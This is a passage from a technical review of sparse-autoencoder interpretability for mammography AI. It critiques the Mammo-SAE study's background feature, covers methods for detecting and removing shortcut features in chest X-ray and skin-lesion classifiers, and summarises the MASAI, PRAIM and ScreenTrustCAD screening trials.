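On average, the fine-tuned models have higher mAP than the frozen ones, about three times as high for calcifications and six times as high for masses. Nakka calls the advantage consistent, but the fine-tuned model scores lower at ranks 2, 3 and 4 for calcifications and at ranks 5, 6 and 8 for masses. These comparisons by rank mean little, however, because the two models may not have the same feature at a given rank.

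Nakka trained the SAE on a fine-tuned model, so it may lack good directions for what the frozen encoder represents, which complicates the comparison of averages. The fine-tuned mass model also used an SAE trained on a different model and had the best average, so a mismatch doesn't always prevent good overlap. But the frozen encoder may differ more than the mass model does from the model used to train the SAE. Training a second SAE on the frozen encoder would show whether the mismatch affects its average.

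Nakka infers from the frozen encoder's low scores that this model often relies on spurious or irrelevant background regions. That doesn't follow, because features are ranked by how active they are, not by how much the classifier uses them. The linear layer may give the most active features almost no weight and rely on others lower in the ranking. The frozen encoder's AUC of 0.933 for calcifications must come from some feature that differs between the classes, and that feature may not be among the 10 that Nakka mapped.

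Nakka also found that the class means were further apart after fine-tuning. Some increase is expected, since fine-tuning trains the encoder to separate the two classes. Nakka calculated the means on training images, so part of the increase may reflect memorisation. Calculating them on test images would show how much of the separation carries over to new patients.

### A background feature that is on in both classes

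The paper's most specific evidence for confounding comes from two latent features in the calcification model. Feature 13867, which ranks first for images with suspicious calcifications (mAP 0.256), became much more active in those images after fine-tuning. Feature 15699 activates on a background region and is active in both classes, before and after fine-tuning. From its position in the paper's heat maps, it appears to be the second-ranked feature, with an mAP of 0.007. Nakka takes feature 15699 as evidence that the model "partially relies on non-discriminative or confounding features".

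However, a non-discriminative feature is not the same as a confounding one. A feature can act as a shortcut only if it helps predict the label, and a feature that is equally active in both classes doesn't do that on average, as the classifier's formula shows.

Suppose the network averages the activations over all the cells of its final grid and then applies a linear layer with weights *w* and constant *b*. In the reconstruction, each latent feature *t* adds its own list of decoder weights, *d*ₜ, multiplied by its activation. The log odds of the score are then

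log odds = *b* + Σₜ *a*ₜ *z̄*ₜ, with *a*ₜ = *w* · *d*ₜ

Here *z̄*ₜ is the average of feature *t* over the image, and *a*ₜ is its effective weight in the classifier. Averaging over the images in each class and subtracting gives the class gap, which is the difference in average log odds between images with the finding and images without it:

class gap = Σₜ *a*ₜ × [*m*ₜ(1) − *m*ₜ(0)]

The terms *m*ₜ(1) and *m*ₜ(0) are the same class means Nakka used for the ranking. A feature therefore contributes its effective weight times the difference between its class means. If the means are equal, the feature contributes nothing, no matter how active it is or how large its weight.

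The two invented features from the ranking example show how this works. The weights are also invented.

| Feature | Effective weight | Mean with finding | Mean without finding | Contribution to class gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calcification | 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Background | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With *b* = −4, the average log odds are −0.8 for images with the finding and −1.8 for those without. Removing the background feature lowers both averages by 2.0, to −2.8 and −3.8, so the gap between them is still 1.0. The background feature therefore doesn't help separate the classes, even though it adds more to each image's log odds than the calcification feature does.

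The argument holds only if the classifier is linear and the model uses average pooling. Nakka describes the classifier as a single fully connected layer, which is linear. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a linear classifier but don't mention the pooling step. EfficientNet normally averages over its final grid, and the B5 version has 2,048 features at that point, which matches the size of the SAE's input. If the model took the highest value in the grid instead of the average, the class means would no longer determine the gap.

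Nakka doesn't report the effective weight of feature 15699 or how close its two class means are. A small difference could matter if the weight is large. For example, a difference of 0.02 with a weight of 20 would add 0.4 to the class gap. Anyone with the model could calculate this contribution for all 16,384 features without retraining.

### What equal means leave open

The class gap is a difference between averages, while the AUC depends on how individual images rank. A feature with equal class means can still change the AUC if it varies from image to image. Usually this variation is noise that makes the two classes overlap more, so removing the feature would raise the AUC.

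A background feature can also be useful. Suppose a high-contrast scanner raises the background feature and also slightly raises the calcification feature, whether or not there are calcifications. The classifier could cancel the scanner's effect on the calcification feature by giving the background feature a negative weight. Removing the background feature would then lower the AUC, even though the model was using it to correct for the scanner and not as a shortcut.

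The averages can also hide opposite patterns in different groups. If images with calcifications had higher values of the feature than images without them at one of the two Hanoi hospitals, but lower values at the other, the differences could cancel out in the combined data.

The missing constant terms may explain why the SAE has an always-active background feature. Large parts of a mammogram are blank, and blank cells probably produce similar activations in every image. An SAE without constants has to use latent features to reconstruct them. For this reason, the aircraft study subtracts the average activation before training, so that the SAE learns how examples differ rather than what they share. If Nakka's code matches the formula in the paper, feature 15699 may just represent empty background.

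The feature's location may not show which part of the image it responds to. Each cell in the final grid draws on a wide area of the image, and EfficientNet also rescales its features using averages over the whole image. A cell above an empty area can therefore carry information about the breast. Editing the pixels in that area would show whether the information comes from there.

### How the feature could cause errors elsewhere

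A feature that contributes nothing to the class gap in VinDr-Mammo can still cause problems at another hospital. If it fires on blank cells, its average over the image measures how much of the image is blank, which depends on breast size, detector size and how the software crops the image.

If another hospital's images were 70% blank instead of 50%, the background feature's mean in the invented example would rise from 0.50 to 0.70 in both classes, adding 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 to the log odds of every image.

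| | Average log odds, first hospital | Equivalent score | Average log odds, second hospital | Equivalent score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With finding | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Without finding | −1.8 | 0.14 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.25, a typical image without the finding would be flagged at the second hospital but not at the first. The Scottish service saw this kind of problem with Mia, whose recall rate jumped after a software update on the mammography machines. If every image's score shifts by the same amount, the AUC within each hospital stays the same, but pooling the two hospitals' exams would distort the overall AUC, as the difference between US and UK scores did in Tsue and colleagues' study.

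This would be a failure to generalise rather than a shortcut learned from VinDr-Mammo, because the feature didn't predict the label in that dataset. Balancing the training data by class wouldn't help if the feature is already balanced, but fixing the crop or setting a new threshold might.

### Tests that could settle the question

Nakka lists several limitations, including the study's focus on the final layer, two findings and the top 10 features for each class. The study also never tests a background feature separately or compares one with a known confounder, which is the larger gap for anyone interested in shortcuts.

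| Missing test | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Set feature 15699 alone to zero | Whether the ranking of images depends on it, or only the overall level of the scores |
| Calculate each feature's contribution to the class gap | Which features separate the classes, including those outside the top 10 |
| Compare the feature between scanners, hospitals and images with and without view markers | Whether it follows a possible confounder |
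| Replace the background pixels and leave the breast unchanged | Whether the information comes from the background |
| Run the unchanged model and SAE on a second dataset | Whether the feature shifts at a new site and moves the scores with it |

Like probing, comparing the feature between scanners would show only that it encodes the scanner, not that the model uses that information as a shortcut.

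Setting dark pixels to zero removes faint background noise but leaves bright printed text, such as view markers. A background feature could therefore represent either empty space or a label in the corner, and these have very different implications. Comparing heat maps from a few hundred images with and without markers would probably be enough to tell which it represents.

The best test of a suspected shortcut would use balanced data. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses such a test for language models. Researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from SAE features, using data in which profession is correlated with gender. They then set the features that encode gender to zero and measure accuracy on data without the correlation. The equivalent for mammography would be to train a calcification classifier on data in which most positive images come from one scanner, remove the scanner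 features, and test it on data in which each scanner has the same share of positive images.

As of October 2026, no follow-up to Mammo-SAE appears to have run any of these tests. The closest related work is *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which examines what concepts mammography models learn at different layers and how fine-tuning changes them, but it doesn't replicate the SAE study.

Nakka's project page, *MammoSAE* (2025), doesn't link to any code, and no public repository for the SAE seems to exist. Other researchers could still rebuild it, because Mammo-CLIP's code and trained models are public, VinDr-Mammo is available and the paper gives the main training settings. A rebuilt SAE would number its features differently, so researchers would first have to find the counterpart of feature 15699 by where it fires and how active it is in each class.

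## How far sparse features can be trusted, and whether they can remove a shortcut

Nakka ranked sparse features by how active they were, which doesn't show how much a classifier uses them. Other studies rank features by their effect on the score, or remove suspected shortcut features and check whether the classifier then makes fewer errors. Removing these features has reduced errors caused by chest drains in X-rays and bandages in photographs of skin. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tried this on a scanner or hospital shortcut in mammography, where the cue is harder to see and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

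### Ranking features by their effect on a risk score

In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to Mammo-CLIP on 821,326 screening mammograms from four US institutions. They froze its image encoder and added layers that predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. They trained these layers to imitate the scores of MIRAI, an existing risk model, so the layers may have learned any shortcut that MIRAI uses. On exams from Boston, the new model had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for MIRAI.

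To explain the scores, Ghosh and colleagues trained a nested (or "Matryoshka") SAE of the same size as Nakka's. It must reconstruct the activations at several levels of sparsity, from 64 features up to all 16,384. This encourages a small set of features to capture the broad patterns, while larger sets add detail.

They ranked the features by Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for a score among its inputs. The calculation turns features on one at a time in a random order and records how much the risk score *R* changes when feature *t* joins the set *B* of features already on:

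Shapley value of *t* = average over orders of [*R*(*B* with *t*) − *R*(*B*)]

Nobody could try every order of 16,384 features, so they averaged over 100 random ones.

This improves on Nakka's ranking because a feature that doesn't affect the model's output gets no credit. But it can still rank a background feature too high if that feature is on in every image. For a linear score, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times its activation. With the invented numbers used for Mammo-SAE, the background feature would get 4 × 0.50 = 2.0 in a typical image with calcifications, and the calcification feature would get 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. The background feature would therefore rank higher even though it doesn't help separate the classes. The risk model isn't linear, but it has the same problem because the calculation compares each feature's activation with zero. Comparing it with the feature's average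 in cancer-free exams would cancel the constant part.

The method also links each high-ranking feature to a sentence in the radiologist's report. Mammo-FM can measure the similarity between an image and a sentence, so Ghosh and colleagues set one feature to zero and looked for the sentence whose similarity fell most. In one high-risk exam, the top feature was active on a mass in the left breast, and the linked sentence was "Mass in the left breast needs additional imaging". However, the procedure returns a sentence for every feature, even one unrelated to the findings. Reports seldom describe a scanner's contrast, so a contrast feature would probably get a clinical sentence too. Repeating the procedure with other patients' reports would show how large a fall in similarity can arise by chance.

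Ghosh and colleagues validated the reconstruction but not the explanations. On VinDr-Mammo, the AUC for masses was 0.77 with reconstructed activations and 0.79 with the originals, and for calcifications it was 0.95 with both. They offer only example cases as evidence that features mean what their sentences suggest. They list scanner and demographic biases as possible limitations, but don't compare any feature across scanners or hospitals in their main analysis.

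In the Boston data, 21% of exams from women with an earlier biopsy were cancer cases, compared with 7% of the others, by the paper's counts. A feature that detects biopsy clips could therefore raise the risk score. If it did, a radiologist would need to know that the score came from a clip and not from a visible mass.

### Sparse features in CT and MRI models

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* applies nested SAEs to two general image models: BiomedParse, trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, trained mostly on other kinds. The task is to recognise anatomy in a dataset of 909,873 CT and MRI images. A copy of BiomedParse with random weights serves as a control. The ranges cover 32 SAE designs per model, and the best sparse AUCs are calculated from the paper's percentages.

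| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.890 to 0.941 | 0.649 to 0.841 | 0.587 to 0.915 |
| AUC with the original activations | 0.907 | 0.912 | not given |
| AUC with sparse features | 0.82 at best | 0.85 at best | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Coherence score | 0.036 to 0.394 | 0.356 to 0.714 | 0.038 to 0.202 |

The coherence score is high when the ten images that activate a feature most all show the same few organs. DINOv3's features scored higher, although its SAEs reconstructed less of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to useful features. The random network is even stronger evidence of this, because some of its SAEs reconstructed over 90% of activations that held little information about anatomy.

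Recovering 87.8% of the AUC with 10 BiomedParse features is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, which is already 55% of 0.907. The 10 features recover about 73% of the AUC above chance.

The study compares the two models' overall scores but leaves the similarity of their concepts to future work, so a feature found in one model may have no equivalent in the other.

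A vision-language model wrote a description for each of the 100 most coherent features per model. A separate copy then had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, where guessing would give about 20. Some descriptions concern the type of scan or the imaging plane, so an SAE can isolate traces of how an image was made. But the study didn't run this test on the random network. That control matters because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights also received plausible explanations. A plausible description of a feature, whether written by a person or a machine, isn't evidence that the model uses the feature that way.

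### A planted shortcut with a known answer

Researchers have no reference answer for whether a suspicious feature in a mammography model is really a shortcut. They can test their method by building training data with a known shortcut and checking whether the method finds and removes it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on chest X-rays.

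They selected 576 training X-rays with both a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and a chest drain, and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. A classifier that relies on drains should miss collapsed lungs when there is no drain and raise false alarms when there is a drain but no collapsed lung.

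Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 12,288 latent features on the activations of a frozen image encoder, RAD-DINO, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two training groups. Drains and collapsed lungs always appeared together in the training data, so statistics alone could not show which features represented which. Telling them apart required outside knowledge of what a collapsed lung looks like.

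That knowledge came from Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can read images. For each feature, it saw the five X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active area highlighted, and gave a score from 0 to 10 under each of two sets of instructions. The first set mentioned the drain problem and told the model to look for tubes and lines. The second told it to look only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung, such as medical devices, printed text and image borders. Under the second set, the edge of the collapsed lung and areas without lung markings counted as genuine evidence, and ordinary anatomy as neutral. Fel and colleagues kept features that scored 8 or more, which left 24 from the first set and 38 from the second, with 18 in both. With the second set, the model also found electrode leads and side markers.

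Fel and colleagues didn't delete these features. They used them to sort 600 other X-rays into those with strong and weak signs of the suspected cue, and paired strong with weak images that had the same diagnosis. The average difference between the pairs gives a direction *v* in the encoder's activations. They then retrained the final linear layer with an added penalty, which in its simplest form is

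λ (*w* · *v*)²

where *w* is the layer's list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since *w* · *v* is the cue's effect on the score, the penalty teaches the classifier to ignore the cue while leaving it in the encoder's activations. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one.

The main result is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. It was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training data balanced across the groups. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. Fel and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for patients without drains, but every group's accuracy is at least the worst-group figure. A classifier that matched the balanced result was therefore right for at least 56% of patients without drains, both among those with a collapsed lung and among those without.

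These figures are uncertain because each group has only 25 test patients. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct predictions, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%, so the data can't show that the penalty beats balanced training. The method also needed more information than the paper's term "autonomous" suggests, because Fel and colleagues used drain labels to balance the pool of 600 X-rays and to choose the training settings. They also didn't test any directions from randomly chosen features.

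The experiment still shows that people or machines can pick out shortcut features without labels for each image, at least when the cue is a visible object. The same approach might find biopsy clips or triangular skin markers in mammograms. It would probably work less well for scanner contrast, because highlighting the whole breast gives a viewer little to recognise. The cue in the experiment also matched the label perfectly, which most natural cues don't, so the method might miss a weaker shortcut.

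### Removing features, and simpler alternatives

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, removed a shortcut without retraining the classifier. They used photographs of skin lesions in which half of the benign lesions, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, had a coloured bandage nearby. A classifier can therefore treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign. They calculated how strongly each SAE feature correlated with bandages, set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero and passed the reconstruction to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

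The table compares this with retraining the final layer on images balanced for bandages and diagnosis. It gives accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage, the group most at risk from the shortcut. The number of labels is for each of the four groups.

| | ResNet50, 25 labels | ResNet50, 200 labels | AlexNet, 25 labels | AlexNet, 200 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 33.5% | 33.5% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
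| Sparse features removed | 74.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Final layer retrained | 20.6% | 73.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

Removing features had a clear advantage over retraining when labels were scarce, but with 200 labels per group, retraining did about as well on one network and better on the other. Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed level until they had removed over 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises the question of how specific the effect is, and they describe no control that removes random features.

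Simple methods have also done well on text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, which removes unintended signals from a classifier through its sparse features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a simpler approach on a test like the one in *Aligned Training*, where profession is linked to gender. Training on the biased data with gender-related words removed gave 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for training on unbiased data. The comparison comes from a single training run, but it shows that success on this test doesn't require an SAE.

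In the chest X-ray experiment too, a direction calculated from ordinary drain labels closed most of the gap to balanced training. If a developer already suspects a cue and has labels for it, a simple method such as painting over view markers or balancing the training data should come first. SAEs are more useful when nobody has thought to label the cue, as with the electrode leads found in the search for spurious features.

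### Features that change from one training run to the next

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a different random start, or seed, can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for a language model were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, as Nakka's was, were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, the type used in the chest drain experiment. Even so, a Mammo-SAE retrained from a different seed might have no counterpart of feature 15699, the background feature that Nakka singled out.

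Gerasimov and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, but each SAE seemed to divide that region differently. A finding about a group of features may therefore still hold after retraining, even if the individual features change.

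A feature that points the same way in another SAE may be active in different parts of the image, so removing it may not have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this on two general image encoders in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by removing a feature and, separately, its closest match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the encoder's output was at most 25% of the squared size of the original feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and SAE size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

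A cheaper check compares what the two features add at the layer where the SAE sits:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across image regions, and *r* is the ratio of their activation strengths. With *r* = 1, *c* = 0.96 and ρ = 0.90, the error is 27%, which is over the 25% limit, so the match fails even though the directions are almost identical. This check wrongly predicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs.

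A method for removing a shortcut has to give similar results each time it is run. Ahsan and colleagues retrained their SAE with three seeds, and the ResNet50 accuracies in the table varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point. They selected features again for each seed by their correlation with bandages, so the SAE didn't have to learn the same features each time.

### Split concepts and missing information

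An SAE can also split one concept over several features, as Mencattini and colleagues, cited by Li, found in image models. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, which is consistent with this, though the eight may also have covered several different cues. If four features each carry a quarter of a scanner's effect, removing only one will make the shortcut look four times weaker than it is. Researchers can check for this by removing features one after another, starting with those most strongly linked to the scanner, and seeing whether the combined effect keeps growing.

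The SAE may also lose the information that matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that SAEs trained on a single domain, in its case medical text, leave little unexplained and can learn all the features the domain needs. That conclusion seems too strong, because an SAE could leave little unexplained and still miss a shortcut that accounts for only a tiny share of the variation in the activations.

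Part of the problem has a simple fix. Instead of replacing the activations *x* with the SAE's reconstruction, Li subtracted only what the chosen feature had contributed:

*x*′ = *x* − *zₜdₜ*

where *zₜ* is the feature's activation and *dₜ* its list of decoder weights. Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so reconstruction error can't cause the change in the score. This doesn't help to find a shortcut that the SAE never captured. If the classifier still favours one scanner after researchers have removed every feature linked to it, the cue may lie in the part that the SAE missed.

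### Testing one suspected feature in mammography

A test of a background feature like Nakka's should first measure how strongly the feature is linked to the scanner or hospital, separately in exams with and without cancer. Suppose the feature's average activation is 0.6 on a newer scanner and 0.2 on an older one, whether or not the woman has cancer. If 80% of cancers and 40% of non-cancers come from the newer scanner, the feature averages 0.52 in cancers and 0.36 in non-cancers, so it looks like a sign of cancer although it responds only to the scanner. Comparing scanners within each class reveals the scanner's effect, because the averages are 0.6 and 0.2 in both classes.

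The next step is to subtract only the suspected feature from the activations and see how the scores change. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares removing one feature with removing a random one, which is a useful design. A mammography study could compare the suspected feature with 100 random features, each removed separately, that are active about as often and contribute about as much to the activations. The suspected feature should have a larger effect than at least 95 of them.

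Researchers should then compare the scores on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting exams, as Tsue and colleagues did, and also within each scanner. Each role that the feature might play predicts a different pattern:

| Role of the feature | Bias-aligned AUC after removal | Bias-conflicting AUC after removal | AUC within one scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner shortcut | Falls | Rises | Little change |
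| Correction for the scanner's effect | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Evidence of cancer | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Same addition to every score | No change | No change | No change |

Measuring the AUC within one scanner is a check against removing too much. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the scanner may be linked to disease severity and lesion visibility as well as to artefacts, so forcing a model to ignore the scanner can also remove real information.

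The test also needs enough bias-conflicting cancers. Tsue and colleagues had only 14 in their US scanner comparison. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.85 would be about ±0.13 with 14 cancers, compared with ±0.03 with 200. The change in AUC after removal is somewhat more certain than either AUC, because both AUCs come from the same exams.

Researchers should then repeat the removal at a new hospital where the scanner isn't linked to cancer, or where the link is reversed. They should keep the same classifier, SAE and feature. If the feature was a shortcut, removing it should improve the ranking of exams from different scanners. At a hospital with a single scanner, removing it may leave the AUC unchanged, so researchers should also count the false alarms at the original threshold.

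Researchers could test the procedure by planting a shortcut. They would train a second classifier on cancers from one scanner and non-cancers from another, then run the same steps on it. If the procedure fails to find a scanner feature in this second classifier, a negative result for the original classifier is very weak evidence that it has no shortcut.

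## Screening trials and what their outcomes can show

Screening trials in which radiologists read mammograms with AI count the cancers found, the women recalled and the interval cancers that appear later. These outcomes matter most to a screening programme, and a model made useless by shortcuts should do badly on them. But a trial tests the AI and the radiologists together, on the trial's scanners, so a good result is only indirect evidence of how the model works.

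### MASAI: a randomised trial on one type of scanner

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, and as of October 2026 no second one appears to have published results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial. From April 2021 to December 2022, four sites in southwest Sweden enrolled 105,934 women and imaged them all on the same scanner model, the GE Senographe Pristina. Software randomly assigned each exam to a group after the images were taken, so differences between women or sites could favour one group only by chance.

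In the control group, two radiologists read each exam, as is standard. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara (version 1.7.0) scored each exam from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For exams with scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas after first looking without them. They were instructed to recall women whose exams scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

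Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
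| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The main question was whether it would leave more interval cancers, and the trial set the acceptable increase at 20%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly met the trial's limit because the upper end of that range is below 20%. But the range also includes an increase, so the press text that ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes too far in presenting the 12% reduction as an established effect.

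The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the other 65. The rest would presumably have been found at a later screen or never have caused symptoms, and both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Most of the extra cancers (53 of 76) were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless.

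These gains came from the whole reading procedure. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in the trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that they showed radiologists the scores to influence them. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women from a low-risk list and miss fewer cancers on a high-risk one.

The way radiologists worked with the AI may also have changed over time. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives rates for the remaining women of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without, or 57% more with AI. The Transpara version stayed the same, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the system and trusted it more, though chance could also explain the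 increase.

### PRAIM: five scanner makes, but no random assignment

The German PRAIM study covers much more varied equipment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites on scanners from five manufacturers. The AI system was Vara MG, and the study team included employees of its maker, Vara.

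The system tagged more than half of all exams as "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used Vara's viewing software.

Radiologists chose the software for each exam, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest. As a result, 46.7% of control exams lacked the "normal" tag, compared with 40.6% of AI-supported ones. The tag was a confounder because it was linked both to the choice of software and to cancer.

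Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability *e* that an exam with a given tag and a given set of readers would be AI-supported, then weighted each AI-supported exam by 1 − *e* and each control exam by *e*. For example, if one set of readers used the AI software for 90 of 100 exams with the same tag, *e* is 0.9. The 90 AI-supported exams count as 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the 10 control exams as 10 × 0.9 = 9, so these exams have the same total weight in both groups.

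| | AI, unweighted | Control, unweighted | AI, weighted | Control, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancers (5.7% to 30.8%) at a similar recall rate. The weighting matters because it reverses the direction of the last two comparisons. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%). They conclude that no confounding remained, but the interval is wide enough to allow a bias of several percent. PRAIM is good evidence that AI-supported reading can work on mixed equipment, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI for the size of the benefit.

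PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as an independent reader

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the AI's output while reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists assessed every exam, and the AI assessed it separately. The trial included 55,581 women at one Swedish hospital and used Lunit Insight MMG, version 1.1.6, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading* (Hall, 2023). An exam with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

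This design compares combinations of readers on the same women. In one such study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women (3% to 6%), according to Eisemann and colleagues' summary. Karolinska Institutet (2023) lists Lunit among the study's funders.

People still made the final decision. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women more often had cancer if the AI had flagged the exam than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the consensus panel may have accepted only the most convincing ones.

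The largest new evaluation of 2026, apart from MASAI's follow-up, is a British one by Kelly and colleagues. In a simulation on past exams, replacing the second reader with Google's system raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The system had no influence on care in their live test, so the test could not show what radiologists would have done with its advice.

### What the results reveal about the model

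All three studies support the conclusion that, in these programmes and on this equipment, reading with AI found at least as many cancers at a similar recall rate. MASAI also provides some evidence about what Transpara responds to. Lång and colleagues report the number of cancers found at each score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The third row is calculated by subtraction.

| Transpara score | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
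| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, excluding the highest group | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| Highest group (about 1% of exams) | 490 | 136 | 278 |

More than a quarter of the exams in the highest group led to a cancer diagnosis. Differences in country, exam type or scanner model, the main shortcuts that Tsue and colleagues studied, can't explain this, because every exam was a screening exam from the same Swedish region and scanner model. Markers for lumps that women had noticed can't explain much of it, since reported symptoms accounted for only 11 of the 416 recalls at a score of 10. Scars and clips from earlier cancers probably don't explain it either, as only 2% of the women had had breast cancer before. Transpara was probably responding mainly to signs of cancer in the breast.

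The radiologists knew the scores, which may have led them to find more cancers among high-scoring exams and fewer among low-scoring ones, exaggerating the contrast between the rows. But pathologists confirmed the 136 cancers in the highest group, so those cancers were real regardless of what the radiologists expected.

MASAI's use of a single scanner model also limits what its result can show. If Transpara had learned to give higher scores to images from certain scanners, the effect would have been about the same for every woman in the trial, so nobody would have noticed. Its training images came from several manufacturers, so it could have learned such a cue. ScreenPoint had calibrated the system to give about 10% of exams a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one. The population or the images may explain the difference.

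These results also don't apply to the models in most shortcut studies. Tsue and colleagues trained their final models on whole-image labels, whereas the developers of Transpara and Vara used large numbers of outlined findings. Outlines make a network more likely to learn the lesion, but it can still learn a shortcut too. Likewise, finding a shortcut in a research model doesn't prove that a commercial product has it. Outside researchers can't examine Transpara's internal features because its software and source code are not public.

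### Results by scanner, site and marked location

The main reports from MASAI and PRAIM don't break down cancer detection by site. PRAIM used five makes of scanner, but its subgroup analyses cover age, breast density and screening round, not scanner make. Its software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models, and the results combine all the versions.

An average can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose that AI raises detection from 5.0 to 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women on scanners that take 90% of the images, and lowers it from 5.0 to 4.0 on the others. Overall detection still rises by 25%, to 6.25 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues have released anonymised data on individual women, so other researchers could check for such failures if the files identify the scanner or site.

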